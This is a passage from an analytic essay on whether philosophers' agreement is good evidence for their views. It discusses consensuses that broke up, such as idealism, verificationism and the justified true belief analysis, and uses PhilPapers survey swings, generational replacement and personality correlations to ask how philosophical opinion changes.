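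Bourget and Chalmers do not offer even individual results as a guide to the truth because, as they say in their article on the 2009 survey, there is arguably less convergence in philosophy than in science. They value the surveys partly because philosophers constantly rely on impressions of what their colleagues believe, for example when deciding which claims they can assume without argument. A philosopher who accepts the analytic–synthetic distinction might leave it out of an article because she wrongly believes that most philosophers reject it, and the article would be worse by her own standards.

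Their caution is wise, and the disease and trolley experiments support it more directly than the lack of convergence does. The experiments show that large majorities of philosophers can depend on something irrelevant to the right answer. Lack of convergence is a weaker reason for caution because a majority that never grows can still be informative.

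## Past agreements in philosophy that broke up

The PhilPapers surveys go back only to 2009, and a majority that has held since then may still break up. Around 1900, idealists were among Britain's most influential philosophers, but only about 7% of respondents to the 2020 survey favoured idealism about the external world. If philosophers usually abandon what they once agreed on, their present agreements are probably temporary too. Five well-known cases seem to support this worry, although in most of them it is hard to show that philosophers ever agreed.

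### British idealism

Idealists such as F. H. Bradley and Bernard Bosanquet held that reality is ultimately mental or spiritual, and many of them thought it a single whole. G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell published attacks on idealism in 1903, but Cambiaso and Romeo (2021) show that its defeat came much later. They went through the British journal *Mind* from 1876 to 1945 and identified 36 idealists, who wrote 15% of its articles. The idealists' share peaked at 22% in 1896–1905 and was still 19% in 1916–1925. It then fell to 10% in the next decade and 6% in the one after. Many idealists had died in the early 1920s, and Moore had become the journal's editor in 1921, so his and Russell's arguments may not have been the main cause of the decline.

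A fifth of the articles is far from a majority, though the number of articles on a view doesn't show how many philosophers held it. In *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1*, Weatherson used a computer to sort the articles in twelve leading journals by topic, and he describes realism as rising from a fringe view to the mainstream. *A big-data contribution to the history of philosophy* (2020), a summary of his results, reports that idealism was the top topic from the 1890s into the 1940s. But a topic can rank first out of ninety with a modest share of the articles, and critics of idealism write about it too.

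It is also unclear what the idealists agreed on. Cambiaso and Romeo could find no clear set of theses that all idealists shared, and identified them partly by how they described themselves and one another. Idealism was prominent, but that does not show that most philosophers gave the same answer to any particular question.

### The verification principle

The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted a test to separate factual claims from nonsense. According to their verification principle, a sentence that is not true or false by definition is meaningful only if some possible observation would count for or against it. A. J. Ayer made the principle famous in Britain with *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). In his version, a statement passes the test if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation that those premises alone do not entail.

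Isaiah Berlin pointed out in 1939 that Ayer's verification test counts almost any sentence as meaningful. "The Absolute is lazy" passes, for example, because together with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this page is white" it entails that the page is white, which the premise does not entail alone. Ayer tightened the test in 1946, but the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1949 that for practically any statement, either it or its negation would still pass. Verhaegh (2025) recounts in *Justified True Belief* that other critics argued that the principle undermined itself, or that it was useless because we must already understand a sentence to know how to verify it.

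Historians differ about how far the principle ever prevailed. According to the publisher's summary of *Verificationism* (1995), a history of the idea, it "dominated" philosophy from the 1930s to the 1960s. Weatherson's data suggest it was much less dominant. In *Verification*, a section of his book, he assigns 403 articles to the topic, about 1.3% of the total, many of them about the principle's problems. By 1951, its defenders were repairing it "one patch per puncture". In *Metaphysics*, he looks for the slump in work on metaphysics that the positivists supposedly caused, and finds one only if he counts idealism as metaphysics.

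These accounts are compatible if philosophers constantly discussed the principle without accepting it. Verhaegh writes that positivism dominated philosophical discussion by the late 1930s, but much of that discussion consisted of objections. The 2020 survey did not ask about the principle. Philosophers may have agreed about it most clearly when they later rejected it.

### Sense-data

A round plate looks elliptical from an angle. Sense-datum theorists concluded that we are directly aware of something that really is elliptical, which must be a "sense-datum" because the plate is round. Marion (2009), in *Theory of Knowledge in Britain from 1860 to 1950*, traces Moore's use of the term to two pieces published in 1910. Russell tried to construct the external world out of sense-data, and Ayer gave them a central place in his theory of knowledge in 1940. J. L. Austin attacked Ayer's version in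 lectures at Oxford after the war. He argued that when a straight stick looks bent in water, we see a straight stick that looks bent, and we do not need a second, bent object to explain it.

In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, only 5.0% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the sense-datum theory of perception. No rival has replaced it as the agreed view, since the most popular theory of perception had only 39%.

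Marion doubts that there was ever an agreement for Austin to break. He argues that British philosophers disputed phenomenalism, the view that nothing lies behind sense-data, from the 1850s to the 1950s, with new arguments on both sides at regular intervals. John Cook Wilson opposed it at Oxford long before Austin, and so did Bradley, some of whose arguments the later realists shared. This is good evidence that phenomenalism never won general acceptance, but weaker evidence that belief in sense-data never did, because someone can believe in sense-data and think that physical objects cause them.

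### Knowledge as justified true belief

Textbooks often present Gettier's 1963 paper as the refutation of the traditional definition of knowledge. Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, accepts that Gettier refuted the definition but denies that it was traditional. Only a few passages from before the mid-twentieth century, in Plato, Kant and Russell, can be cited as seeming to state it. Roderick Chisholm, one of the philosophers Gettier criticised, presented his own version as a suggestion in 1957, but called the definition "common" in 1966 and "traditional" in 1977.

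Verhaegh reaches a similar conclusion from nine English-language textbooks published between 1899 and 1959, which rarely offered a definition of knowledge. Many philosophers of the time thought that knowledge was not a kind of belief but a direct grasp of its object. A. D. Woozley still called this the "traditional view" in 1949. Ayer had proposed a definition close to justified true belief two years earlier, and by 1952 Gilbert Ryle described such definitions as "quite a vogue nowadays". So the agreement that Gettier supposedly ended was about fifteen years old, and nobody has shown that most philosophers shared it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* calls the wide acceptance of the justified true belief definition "a bit of a convenient fiction".

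If Dutant is right, though, a far larger agreement broke up at about the same time. He thinks that virtually all Western philosophers before 1950 were "classical infallibilists", who held that to know something is to have a belief with a discernible mark of truth. A mark of truth is a property that only true beliefs can have, and it is discernible if anyone who pays enough attention can tell whether a belief has it. Descartes thought that clearness and distinctness were such a mark. An infallibilist can easily explain why the woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, since everything she can discern is compatible with her being wrong. This would explain why Russell could describe the stopped clock in 1948 without causing a crisis.

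Infallibilism implies that we know very little, as sceptics had argued since antiquity. According to Dutant, analytic philosophers abandoned infallibilism in the mid-twentieth century because they were no longer willing to accept scepticism, and they never returned to it. He calls his claim about earlier philosophers a bold hypothesis and admits to simplifying. The textbook writers Verhaegh discusses fit his claim only loosely, because many of them denied that knowledge was belief, although they too thought that knowledge could not be mistaken.

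Philosophers today are less agreed on whether knowledge is justified true belief than the textbooks suggest. Turri writes in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* that most philosophers think it clearly is not, though he finds one way of resisting Gettier's cases partly successful. In 2020, 23.6% of survey respondents chose justified true belief. The ambiguous label may not fully explain this result, since the figure was 20% even among epistemologists who chose one of the listed answers.

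### Names and descriptions

According to descriptive theories, a name refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. For example, "Aristotle" might mean "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander the Great". Russell and the German logician Gottlob Frege suggested such theories, and others later replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions.

Saul Kripke attacked all these theories in lectures at Princeton in 1970. He imagined a case in which most people believe only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but Gödel actually stole the proof from a man called Schmidt. The descriptive theory implies that those people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Gödel. He suggested that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers that goes back to when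 someone first gave the bearer that name.

Philosophers commonly remember the descriptive theory of names as the orthodoxy before Kripke, but no survey from the 1960s exists to confirm this. The theory also had dissenters. John Stuart Mill had argued in 1843 that names have no descriptive meaning, and Ruth Barcan Marcus compared names to tags in 1961.

Kripke also persuaded philosophers only in part. In 2020, 46.3% of respondents favoured a causal theory of reference like his and 22.1% a descriptive one. But they were more closely divided on what names mean. The Millian view, that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence's meaning, had 38.7% support, and the Fregean view, that it also contributes a way of thinking of the bearer, had 36.1%. Someone can hold the Fregean view without thinking that names are short for descriptions, so many philosophers seem to have dropped the descriptive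 theory but kept the Fregean idea behind it.

### The distinction that Quine failed to abolish

Quine attacked the analytic–synthetic distinction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). To call a sentence analytic, or true because of its meaning, we need to know when two expressions mean the same, and he argued that every attempt to explain this relied on notions as unclear as analyticity itself. He also argued that experience tests our beliefs together, not one by one, so we could give up any of them, even a supposed definition, if that helped the rest fit the evidence.

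Many philosophers came to think that Quine had won his argument against the analytic-synthetic distinction. Even in 2009, philosophers who were asked to predict the results of the PhilPapers Survey expected an even split. In the 2020 survey, 62.5% of respondents accepted the distinction and 25.8% rejected it. At leading departments, the share who rejected it fell from 27% to 21% between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, while the share who accepted it hardly changed.

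Most philosophers may once have agreed with Quine in rejecting the analytic-synthetic distinction, with later philosophers coming to accept it. Or he may have been famous without ever persuading a majority. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson had defended the distinction in 1956, pointing out that people who learn the word "analytic" go on to apply it to new sentences in much the same way. Survey respondents may instead accept a weaker distinction than the one Quine attacked. He himself allowed in 1974 that we might call a sentence analytic if everybody learns that it is true by learning its words. Without an earlier survey, we can't choose between these explanations. But the case gives us reason not to treat the end of an agreement as proof that it was mistaken, since a later generation may restore it.

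### The argument from broken agreements

A critic of present agreements could argue as follows:

1. Most past agreements among philosophers broke up.
2. Present agreements resemble past ones in the ways that matter, because philosophers reach them by similar methods and with as little outside evidence.
3. So most present agreements will probably break up too.

This resembles the pessimistic induction about science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, defenders of this induction argue that the success of current theories is no reason for optimism about their truth, because scientists have abandoned many empirically successful theories after finding them false.

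The second premise is easier to defend for philosophy than for science. In *The Grand Pessimistic Induction*, Park objects to the argument about science on the grounds that present theories are more successful than past ones. Physicalists cannot defend their agreement this way, because physicalism makes no better predictions than idealism did.

The conclusion, however, is weaker, because the scientific argument concerns whether theories are true, while this one concerns only whether philosophers will go on accepting them. We can connect the two because incompatible majorities cannot both be right. Suppose philosophers agreed on ten questions and later reversed themselves on six. Of the 20 majorities, earlier and later, at least six were wrong, so at most 70% were right. If they had reversed themselves on all ten, the figure would be at most 50%. We can calculate this without knowing which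 majorities were right, and it remains possible that all the later ones were.

The argument requires actual cases in which a majority view among philosophers lost its majority. Murphy (2021), in *Meaning and Mistakes in Philosophy and Life*, infers that the history of philosophy is mostly one of mistakes because it is one of contradictions. That may be true, but we can learn little about how long majorities last from schools that never won one.

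### Whether the famous cases are typical

Park also objects that the scientific argument relies on biased statistics, and this objection applies even more strongly to the philosophical version. As Stoljar and Frances complain, people remember dramatic collapses and overlook agreements that last. Suppose that philosophers reached 100 agreements, of which 20 broke up, and that historians remember all 20 but only five of the others. They would then estimate the collapse rate at 80%, when it was actually 20%.

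A more serious problem than bias is the weak evidence that philosophers ever agreed on the views in the five cases. If most philosophers never accepted the verification principle or the definition that Gettier attacked, what happened to those views cannot show that agreements tend to break up. The evidence of agreement is better for idealism, sense-data and descriptive theories of names, but it consists largely of reputation and publication counts. If Dutant's hypothesis is correct, infallibilism would be by far the strongest example, but one example cannot establish what usually happens. This does little to help defenders of present agreements, because the same lack of records makes it hard to show that past agreements lasted.

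### Agreements that ended because of good arguments

Philosophers gave up some of these views because of arguments that still persuade nearly everyone who studies them. Anyone can check, for example, that Ayer's test for meaningfulness counts "the Absolute is lazy" as meaningful. When philosophers give up a view for a reason like that, they have learned something and are unlikely to return to the view. The first premise therefore groups together two very different kinds of event, the discovery of a mistake and a change of mood.

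Philosophers also seem to find checkable mistakes fairly quickly. Berlin's objection came three years after Ayer's book, and Gettier's came sixteen years after Ayer's first version of the definition. An agreement is probably safer than those two agreements were if a counterexample would be easy to recognise and decades of attempts have failed to find one.

This does not help with agreements that no simple counterexample could overturn. Philosophers gave up idealism and infallibilism because they decided that these views required them to accept too much, not because someone found an error that everyone could see. A later generation could decide otherwise. Physicalism and atheism look more like these cases than like Ayer's test. Moreover, today's philosophers are the ones judging which old arguments were good, and many of their predecessors would have counted Quine's among them.

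### Agreements within a few universities

Several of the old agreements involved few people. In the years that Cambiaso and Romeo studied, 23% of the authors in *Mind* wrote 72% of the articles. Verhaegh finds that the debate about knowledge before Gettier was mainly British and centred on Ayer, and that Ayer, Austin, Berlin and Woozley all belonged to the same discussion group in Oxford. Agreement in such a small circle can change when a few members die or move on, so its history may be a poor guide to whether agreement among thousands of philosophers in many countries will last.

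Fahrbach defends science with a related reply in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*. If the amount of research doubles every 20 years, three-quarters of all research dates from the last 40 years, and the theories that scientists discarded long ago come from a small, unrepresentative early part of it.

Growth in the profession strengthens agreement as evidence less in philosophy than in science, because more scientists usually run more experiments, while more philosophers may only have read the same articles. Agreement in a larger profession is less likely to depend on a handful of individuals, but it need not be much stronger evidence than past agreements were.

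### What a fair count would need

A fair count of agreements that broke up would start from questions philosophers were asking at a fixed date, such as 1900 or 1950, chosen by a rule that ignores what happened later. The questions could come from examination papers and textbooks. Researchers would then estimate what share of philosophers accepted each answer by reading what they said about it, including in book reviews and lectures, and not just by counting articles on the topic. They would also have to include agreements that nobody discussed because nobody doubted them.

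They would also need to decide in advance what counts as an agreement breaking up. Philosophers may come to accept a rival answer, divide evenly or lose interest in the question, and only in the first case must one of two majorities have been wrong. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* argues that pessimists about science do better to draw conclusions about particular fields than about science as a whole. The same is probably true of philosophy, where an agreement to reject a definition and an agreement about the nature of reality may have very different chances of lasting.

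Five cases would be too few to estimate how often philosophical agreements break up, even if historians had chosen them at random. If four of five agreements broke up, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 99%. If 40 of 50 did, the range would be about 66% to 90%.

The two PhilPapers surveys are a start on such a count, because the organisers chose the original questions before anyone knew how opinion would change. In 2009, 14 answers each had the support of more than half of all respondents at leading departments, and all 14 were still the most popular answers to their questions in 2020. But eleven years is a short time. If agreements had a half-life of 50 years and broke up independently, we would expect to lose only about two of the 14 by 2020, with a 12% chance of losing none. The same half-life would leave about seven by 2059.

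## Whether philosophers' views change through argument or through replacement

A majority can grow or shrink without anyone changing their mind. Between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, some philosophers retired or died, and departments hired others. If support for a view rose in those years, its opponents may have come to accept it, or supporters may have replaced them.

How philosophers come to agree on a view affects how much evidence their agreement provides. Suppose that over a decade, arguments convert 20% of a view's opponents if the view is true and 10% if it is false. An opponent's conversion then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the view. Now suppose that nobody converts, but departments fill vacancies with the view's supporters because it is fashionable, as they would whether or not it was true. The majority may grow just as fast, but its growth is not evidence that the view is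 true.

Replacement can also track truth if the newcomers are good judges. People who begin studying philosophy without an opinion on free will have no view to protect, so myside bias should affect them less than their teachers. If 60% of newcomers accept a view when it is true and 40% when it is false, each newcomer's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the view. The profession would then move towards the truth even if no established philosopher changed their mind.

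Newcomers to philosophy learn the arguments from teachers who have opinions about them, and they get jobs only if other philosophers like their work. They may also arrive with convictions that their generation shares. So a shift in views due to replacement could be anything from good evidence of progress to no evidence at all, and the only way to tell is to learn how the newcomers formed their views.

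### Dividing a change into two parts

If a group stays the same size and a share s of its members remain throughout, any change in its opinion is the sum of two parts:

total change = s × (change among those who stay) + (1 − s) × (entrants' support − leavers' support)

Suppose support for a view rises from 50% to 56% in a group of 100 philosophers, while 40 of them leave and are replaced by 40 newcomers. Support might have risen by ten points among the 60 who stayed, with the newcomers holding the same views as those who left. Or none of the 60 might have changed their minds, and support could be 15 points higher among the newcomers than it was among those who left. Either change would raise total support by six points, so two ordinary surveys would not show which had happened.

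PhilPapers publishes two comparisons that help answer this question. The first compares 931 philosophers who answered in 2009 with 648 who answered in 2020, at departments chosen in each year by similar criteria, mainly rankings. The second follows people who answered both surveys, wherever they were working by 2020. The percentages published for this second group are consistent with a size of 337.

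Bourget and Chalmers measure movement by an answer's swing, which is the change in its share minus the average change for all answers to that question. In the departments, the share who thought we can know things a priori rose from 71.1% to 74.8%, a gain of 3.7 points. The share who denied it fell from 18.4% to 13.6%, so the average share of the two answers fell by about half a point. The swing towards a priori knowledge was therefore 4.3 points.

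The table gives the six largest swings in the departments and some of the largest among the people who answered twice. It also gives the swing on naturalism about philosophy, which is roughly the view that philosophy is continuous with science.

| Answer | Swing in departments | Swing among the same people |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as "knowing" does not depend on context (invariantism) | −7.5 | −5.4 |
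| Non-classical logic | +6.7 | +4.8 |
| What counts as "knowing" depends on context (contextualism) | +5.1 | +4.1 |
| People can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it | +4.4 | 0.0 |
| We can know things a priori | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| Laws of nature are nothing more than regularities (Humeanism) | +4.3 | +1.9 |
| Do not switch the trolley | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Virtue ethics | +1.9 | +4.4 |
| Moral judgements are not true or false (non-cognitivism) | +1.5 | +4.2 |
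| Abstract objects exist (Platonism) | −0.6 | +3.9 |
| Naturalism about philosophy | −1.7 | +2.8 |

A priori knowledge looks like a clear case of replacement. It gained ground in the departments, while the people who answered twice moved slightly the other way, with eight fewer supporters and two more opponents. If half of the departments' philosophers had stayed and moved like this group, the swing of 4.3 points would require the newcomers to favour a priori knowledge by about ten points more than the leavers did, on the same measure. On abstract objects, individuals seem to have changed their views while the overall balance in the departments stayed the same. Among the people who answered twice, nominalism led Platonism by 133 to 125 in 2009, but Platonism led by 133 to 115 in 2020.

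Bourget and Chalmers also calculated swings in the departments after excluding people who had answered both surveys. Where these differed from the swings among individuals, the views that had done better in the departments were often more popular with younger philosophers. They conclude that younger faculty who had not taken the first survey account for much, but not all, of the difference. This is plausible, but the remaining respondents had not all left or joined a department between the surveys. Someone who worked in the same department throughout but ignored the first invitation is indistinguishable from a new arrival in this calculation, and more than half of those invited in 2009 ignored the invitation.

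The small swings among the same people are weak evidence that philosophers rarely change their views, though Bourget and Chalmers think they tend to confirm that common impression. By a count of their results, 37 of the 67 swings among individuals were under 2 points, compared with 42 of the 67 in the departments. Individuals' opinions moved at least as much as those of the departments, so the small size of their swings is no reason to think that replacement accounts for most of the change.

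### Why a swing may not be a change of mind

A small swing can hide a lot of switching, because people who move in opposite directions cancel out. On Newcomb's problem, the swing among the same people was zero, with one-boxers falling from 78 to 73 and two-boxers from 118 to 113. Perhaps ten people became undecided and nobody else moved, but the totals would be the same if 40 one-boxers had also become two-boxers and 40 two-boxers had gone the other way. So we can't tell from the swing whether philosophers rarely or often change their minds about the problem.

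Some switching would be inconsistency, since many respondents only lean towards an answer and might lean differently on another day. If 60 of the 337 people swapped sides at random on a question with two answers, a swing of about two points in either direction would be normal. The comparison between departments is noisier. If we treat the two sets of respondents as separate random samples, chance could produce a swing of three or four points, and most of the swings in the table are no larger than that.

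The percentages also don't show changes in confidence. Someone who goes from accepting physicalism to barely leaning towards it still counts as a physicalist. For this reason, PhilPapers also publishes weighted results, in which accepting an answer counts for 100, leaning towards it for 75 and being agnostic for 50.

A few of the largest swings are partly due to the survey's design. Non-classical logics, which drop some standard rule such as that every statement is either true or false, had a swing of 6.7, although their share in the departments rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Most of the swing came from classical logic, which fell from 51.6% to 39.8%, while "other" answers grew from 33.0% to 43.2%. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several answers at once, and the comparison counts everyone who did so as "other". Some philosophers who picked classical logic in 2009 may have held the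 same opinion in 2020 and found a better way to express it.

Bourget and Chalmers chose their measure partly to deal with this problem, because the swing is zero if every answer loses the same number of points. But if every answer loses the same proportion of its supporters, the more popular answers lose more points. If a tenth of each side had moved to "other", classical logic would have lost 5.2 points and non-classical logic 1.5, producing a swing of 1.8 towards non-classical logic even though nobody had switched from one to the other.

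The supposed decline of naturalism reflects a fall in the share of philosophers who took either side. In the departments, naturalists fell from 49.8% to 43.2% and non-naturalists from 25.9% to 22.7%, but in both years naturalists made up 66% of those who took a side. So the departments did not turn against naturalism. Among the people who answered twice, it seems to have gained support, rising from 64% to 68% of those who took a side.

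Even the largest swing among individuals, against switching the trolley, may have little to do with people changing their minds. Among the people who answered both surveys, support for switching fell from 92% to 86%. But the first survey did not include the footbridge case, and people who see that case first are less willing to switch the trolley. If half of the respondents in 2020 saw it first, that alone would have lowered support for switching by about six points among those who took a side.

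### Younger and older philosophers

Newcomers are usually younger than the people they replace, so differences between generations suggest how replacement will change philosophers' views. The strongest correlation that Bourget and Chalmers found between year of birth and an answer was 0.27, for the view that it is wrong to eat animals or animal products. The correlation for the view that races are social categories was 0.19. These correlations are modest, since year of birth accounts for about 7% of the variation in answers to the first question and less than 4% to the second.

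Opinion on diet and race has changed outside philosophy too, so younger philosophers may have held these views before they read any of the arguments. That can hardly explain another correlation of 0.19, for the view that "grounding" is the most useful notion for relating different levels of reality. Metaphysicians use the term for the way some facts hold in virtue of others, and few people encounter it outside a seminar. Younger philosophers probably favour it because it was a current topic when they trained.

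None of the questions that Bourget and Chalmers repeated from 2009 appears in their list of the strongest correlations with year of birth. They could therefore measure change only on questions where generations differ little.

These differences may also reflect age rather than generation. If a philosopher who was 35 in 2020 was more likely to be vegan than one who was 65, this may be because of when each was born, or because people give up veganism as they get older. Replacement would make veganism more common only in the first case.

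A second survey doesn't solve this, because it adds a third possible cause, changes over time that affect everyone. Suppose support for a view is one point higher for each later year of birth, and neither ageing nor the passing of time has any effect. Every survey would produce the same figures if support instead fell by one point with each year of age and rose by one point for everyone with each calendar year. Because age is always the current year minus the year of birth, more surveys couldn't separate the three causes without an assumption about one of them, such as that ageing has no effect.

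### Planck's principle

Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, physics has also changed through replacement, so such change cannot be a sign that a field is failing to track the truth.

The evidence that older scientists resist new theories is weak. The first French chemists to accept Lavoisier's theory of combustion were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists were quicker to accept it than older ones only after 1785. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones did. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin note in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that whenever researchers have looked for such resistance to major new theories, they have found little support for it.

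Their own study instead tests whether eminent scientists hold back the ordinary work of their fields. They identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a program that groups medical articles by content to define 3,076 narrow subfields around these scientists' recent papers. For comparison, they matched these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who had not died, choosing papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations.

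After a famous scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ended up in the most cited 1%, but there was no increase in their papers in the least cited quarter. Most of the newcomers came from other subfields, and many were experienced scientists. The dead scientists had seldom controlled grants or journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away mainly because they did not want to challenge a famous figure.

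Philosophers may be similarly reluctant. If critics of a view avoid writing about it while its most famous defender is alive, the literature will make the view seem more widely accepted than it is. But the study measured what scientists published, not what they believed, and Azoulay and colleagues stress that the newcomers' papers did not necessarily overturn earlier findings. The newcomers also published no more overall than before, so they were partly shifting effort between topics. Philosophers also mostly write alone, so a famous philosopher is unlikely to have the large circle of co-authors that kept some outsiders away even after a famous scientist's death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that change may meet less resistance in such fields.

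Edge's *Science Advances By Funerals* (2013) argues that Planck had the wrong cause. On this account, science depends on a steady supply of talented newcomers who want to make their mark by overturning established ideas, as the young Einstein did for quantum theory, whether or not their opponents have died. This is a more encouraging view of replacement, but it also shows that newcomers are not impartial, because their ambition gives them a reason to reject what older colleagues believe even when those colleagues are right. Physicists can test a newcomer's theory, and Einstein's survived, but a young philosopher's attack on an established view faces no such test. A change of generation is therefore weaker evidence of progress in philosophy than in physics, even if it happens in the same way.

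### Philosophers who changed sides

Individual conversions are the clearest cases of change without replacement. Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that Mary, an imagined colour scientist, learns something new when she first sees red, so physicalism is false. He accepted that the felt qualities of experience have no physical effects. By the late 1990s he had become a physicalist, partly because qualities with no physical effects could not have caused him to write about them.

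Laurence BonJour was a leading defender of coherentism, the view that a belief is justified only by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. In 1985 he argued that experience cannot justify a belief. If having an experience is like making a judgement, the experience itself needs justification, and if it isn't, the experience cannot support one judgement over another. He later decided that being aware of an experience is part of having it, not a further judgement that needs support. This removed his main objection to foundationalism, the view that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, and he became a foundationalist.

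Jackson and BonJour each gave up a position that had made him famous, despite myside bias and probably professional interest, so arguments likely changed their minds. BonJour did not join a majority. In 2020, 25% of respondents favoured the kind of foundationalism he adopted, 24% favoured coherentism, and a third view was ahead of both. Because Jackson moved to the majority view, his colleagues' influence is a little harder to rule out. But both published their reasons, and anyone who has weighed those reasons learns little more from knowing that Jackson or BonJour found them convincing.

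Famous conversions are a poor sample, because people remember them for being surprising. We would have better evidence if we knew how many philosophers had moved in each direction and how many held each view to begin with. Jackson's conversion does not seem to have been part of a general movement. Among the people who answered both surveys, the number of physicalists fell from 206 to 200 and the number of non-physicalists rose from 82 to 84. But these totals could hide a pattern that favours physicalism. If ten people had switched in each direction, the totals would not have changed, but 12% of non-physicalists would have given up their view, compared with only 5% of physicalists.

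## Temperament, background and training as predictors of philosophical views

Jackson and BonJour gave reasons for changing their minds, as philosophers nearly always do. William James thought such reasons often matter less than they seem to. He wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that a philosopher's temperament "gives him a stronger bias than any of his more strictly objective premises", although philosophers never mention it when they argue. He contrasted tender-minded philosophers, who go by principles and tend to be idealistic, optimistic, religious and committed to free will, with tough-minded ones, who go by facts and tend to be materialistic, pessimistic, irreligious and fatalistic. If James was right, the majority for physicalism may only mean that philosophy attracts tough-minded people.

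### Testing James's claim

In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson (2021) tested this on professional philosophers. They emailed 3,683 people at leading philosophy programmes and some other universities, and also advertised the survey online. The final sample was 314 philosophers, of whom 264 were professors and the rest postdoctoral researchers or graduate students. Participants answered the 30 questions of the 2009 PhilPapers survey and short questionnaires on topics including their personality, interest in numbers, mental health, drug use and unusual experiences.

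Yaden and Anderson registered their main predictions in advance. Drawing on research about religious people, they expected philosophers who believe in things like God and a non-physical mind to be more agreeable, conscientious and happy than others, less interested in numbers, and worse at puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For these beliefs as a group, only the prediction about interest in numbers came true. The correlation was −0.14, which when squared means that interest in numbers accounted for about 2% of the differences between philosophers on these beliefs.

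They also looked for correlations between every trait and each of the 70 possible answers. After they corrected for the number of answers, gender, age, ethnicity and the five standard personality traits did not predict any view. The strongest link was between theism and having had a life-changing religious experience (a correlation of 0.63, or about 40% of the variance). This is partly trivial, because people who do not believe in God are less likely to describe an experience as religious. Other links were much weaker. For example, philosophers who denied free will were less satisfied with their lives (−0.24), and those who used more marijuana were less likely to think that aesthetic value is objective (−0.25).

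Yaden and Anderson conclude that James "went too far", but their results rule out only fairly large effects. With 314 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to stay significant after their correction, so they would probably have missed anything weaker. Their personality test had just two questions per trait, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are. Some of the links they found may be due to chance, because they corrected for the number of views but not for the number of traits. With about 40 traits, one or two could easily correlate with some view by chance.

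### Extraversion and free will

The best-replicated link between personality and a philosophical opinion concerns free will. In 2009, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely asked 58 people to suppose that earlier events completely cause all our decisions, and that a man decides to kill his wife so he can marry his lover. More extraverted participants agreed more strongly that the man acted freely and was morally responsible. Later experiments in German and Spanish had similar results. In *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (2019), Feltz and Cokely combined 25 studies with 2,811 participants and found an average correlation of 0.19.

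Most of these participants were not philosophers, but expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, measured expertise with a test of knowledge about the free will debate and found that extraversion still influenced experts' judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments on the order of moral cases also gave little reason to think that training removes bias.

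However, the effect was strongest for shocking actions such as murder, at 0.22. For less emotional cases and the general question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, it was only 0.09, which could be due to chance. Philosophers mostly debate the general question, which is the one in the PhilPapers survey. Extraverts may simply be more willing to blame a murderer.

Extraversion also cannot explain much of the 59% support for compatibilism among philosophers. Even if the average philosopher were more extraverted than 84% of the public, which seems unlikely, a correlation of 0.19 would add only about nine percentage points to philosophers' support for compatibilism.

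### Gender, nationality and doctorate

The 2020 PhilPapers survey had many more respondents than Yaden and Anderson's study, so it could detect weaker correlations. The table lists some of the strongest correlations Bourget and Chalmers found between philosophers' backgrounds and their views.

| Background | View | Correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Capitalism is better than socialism | −0.19 | 3.6% |
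| Female | Races are social categories | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| US nationality | There is a god | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| US nationality | Capital punishment is permissible | 0.18 | 3.2% |
| European nationality | Races are social categories | −0.22 | 4.8% |
| US doctorate | There are objective moral facts | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| UK doctorate | Knowledge has no correct analysis | 0.20 | 4.0% |

Being female correlated most strongly (0.21) with the view that things never combine to form a larger object, so that strictly speaking there are no tables. Year of birth predicted philosophical views only slightly better than the factors in the table.

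A correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variance, which makes it sound smaller than it is. If half of all philosophers accept a view and half have a certain trait, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of those with the trait accept the view, compared with 40% of those without it. Someone who knew only whether a philosopher had the trait could guess their view correctly 60% of the time instead of 50%.

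The other 96% of the variance is unexplained. It includes the effects of good reasoning, but also of careless answers, particular teachers and everything else that nobody measured. Yaden and Anderson say in *The prejudices of philosophers* that they do not doubt that impartial analysis of arguments accounts for most of how philosophers reach their views. They may be right, but their survey did not measure this.

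Some of these correlations probably have little to do with philosophy. Americans in general are more religious than Europeans and more likely to support capital punishment, and American philosophers may have held those opinions before they studied philosophy. The correlation between a British doctorate and the view that knowledge has no analysis looks more like an effect of training, because few people have an opinion on that question before they study philosophy, and the view's best-known defender, Timothy Williamson, became a professor at Oxford in 2000.

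### How views cluster

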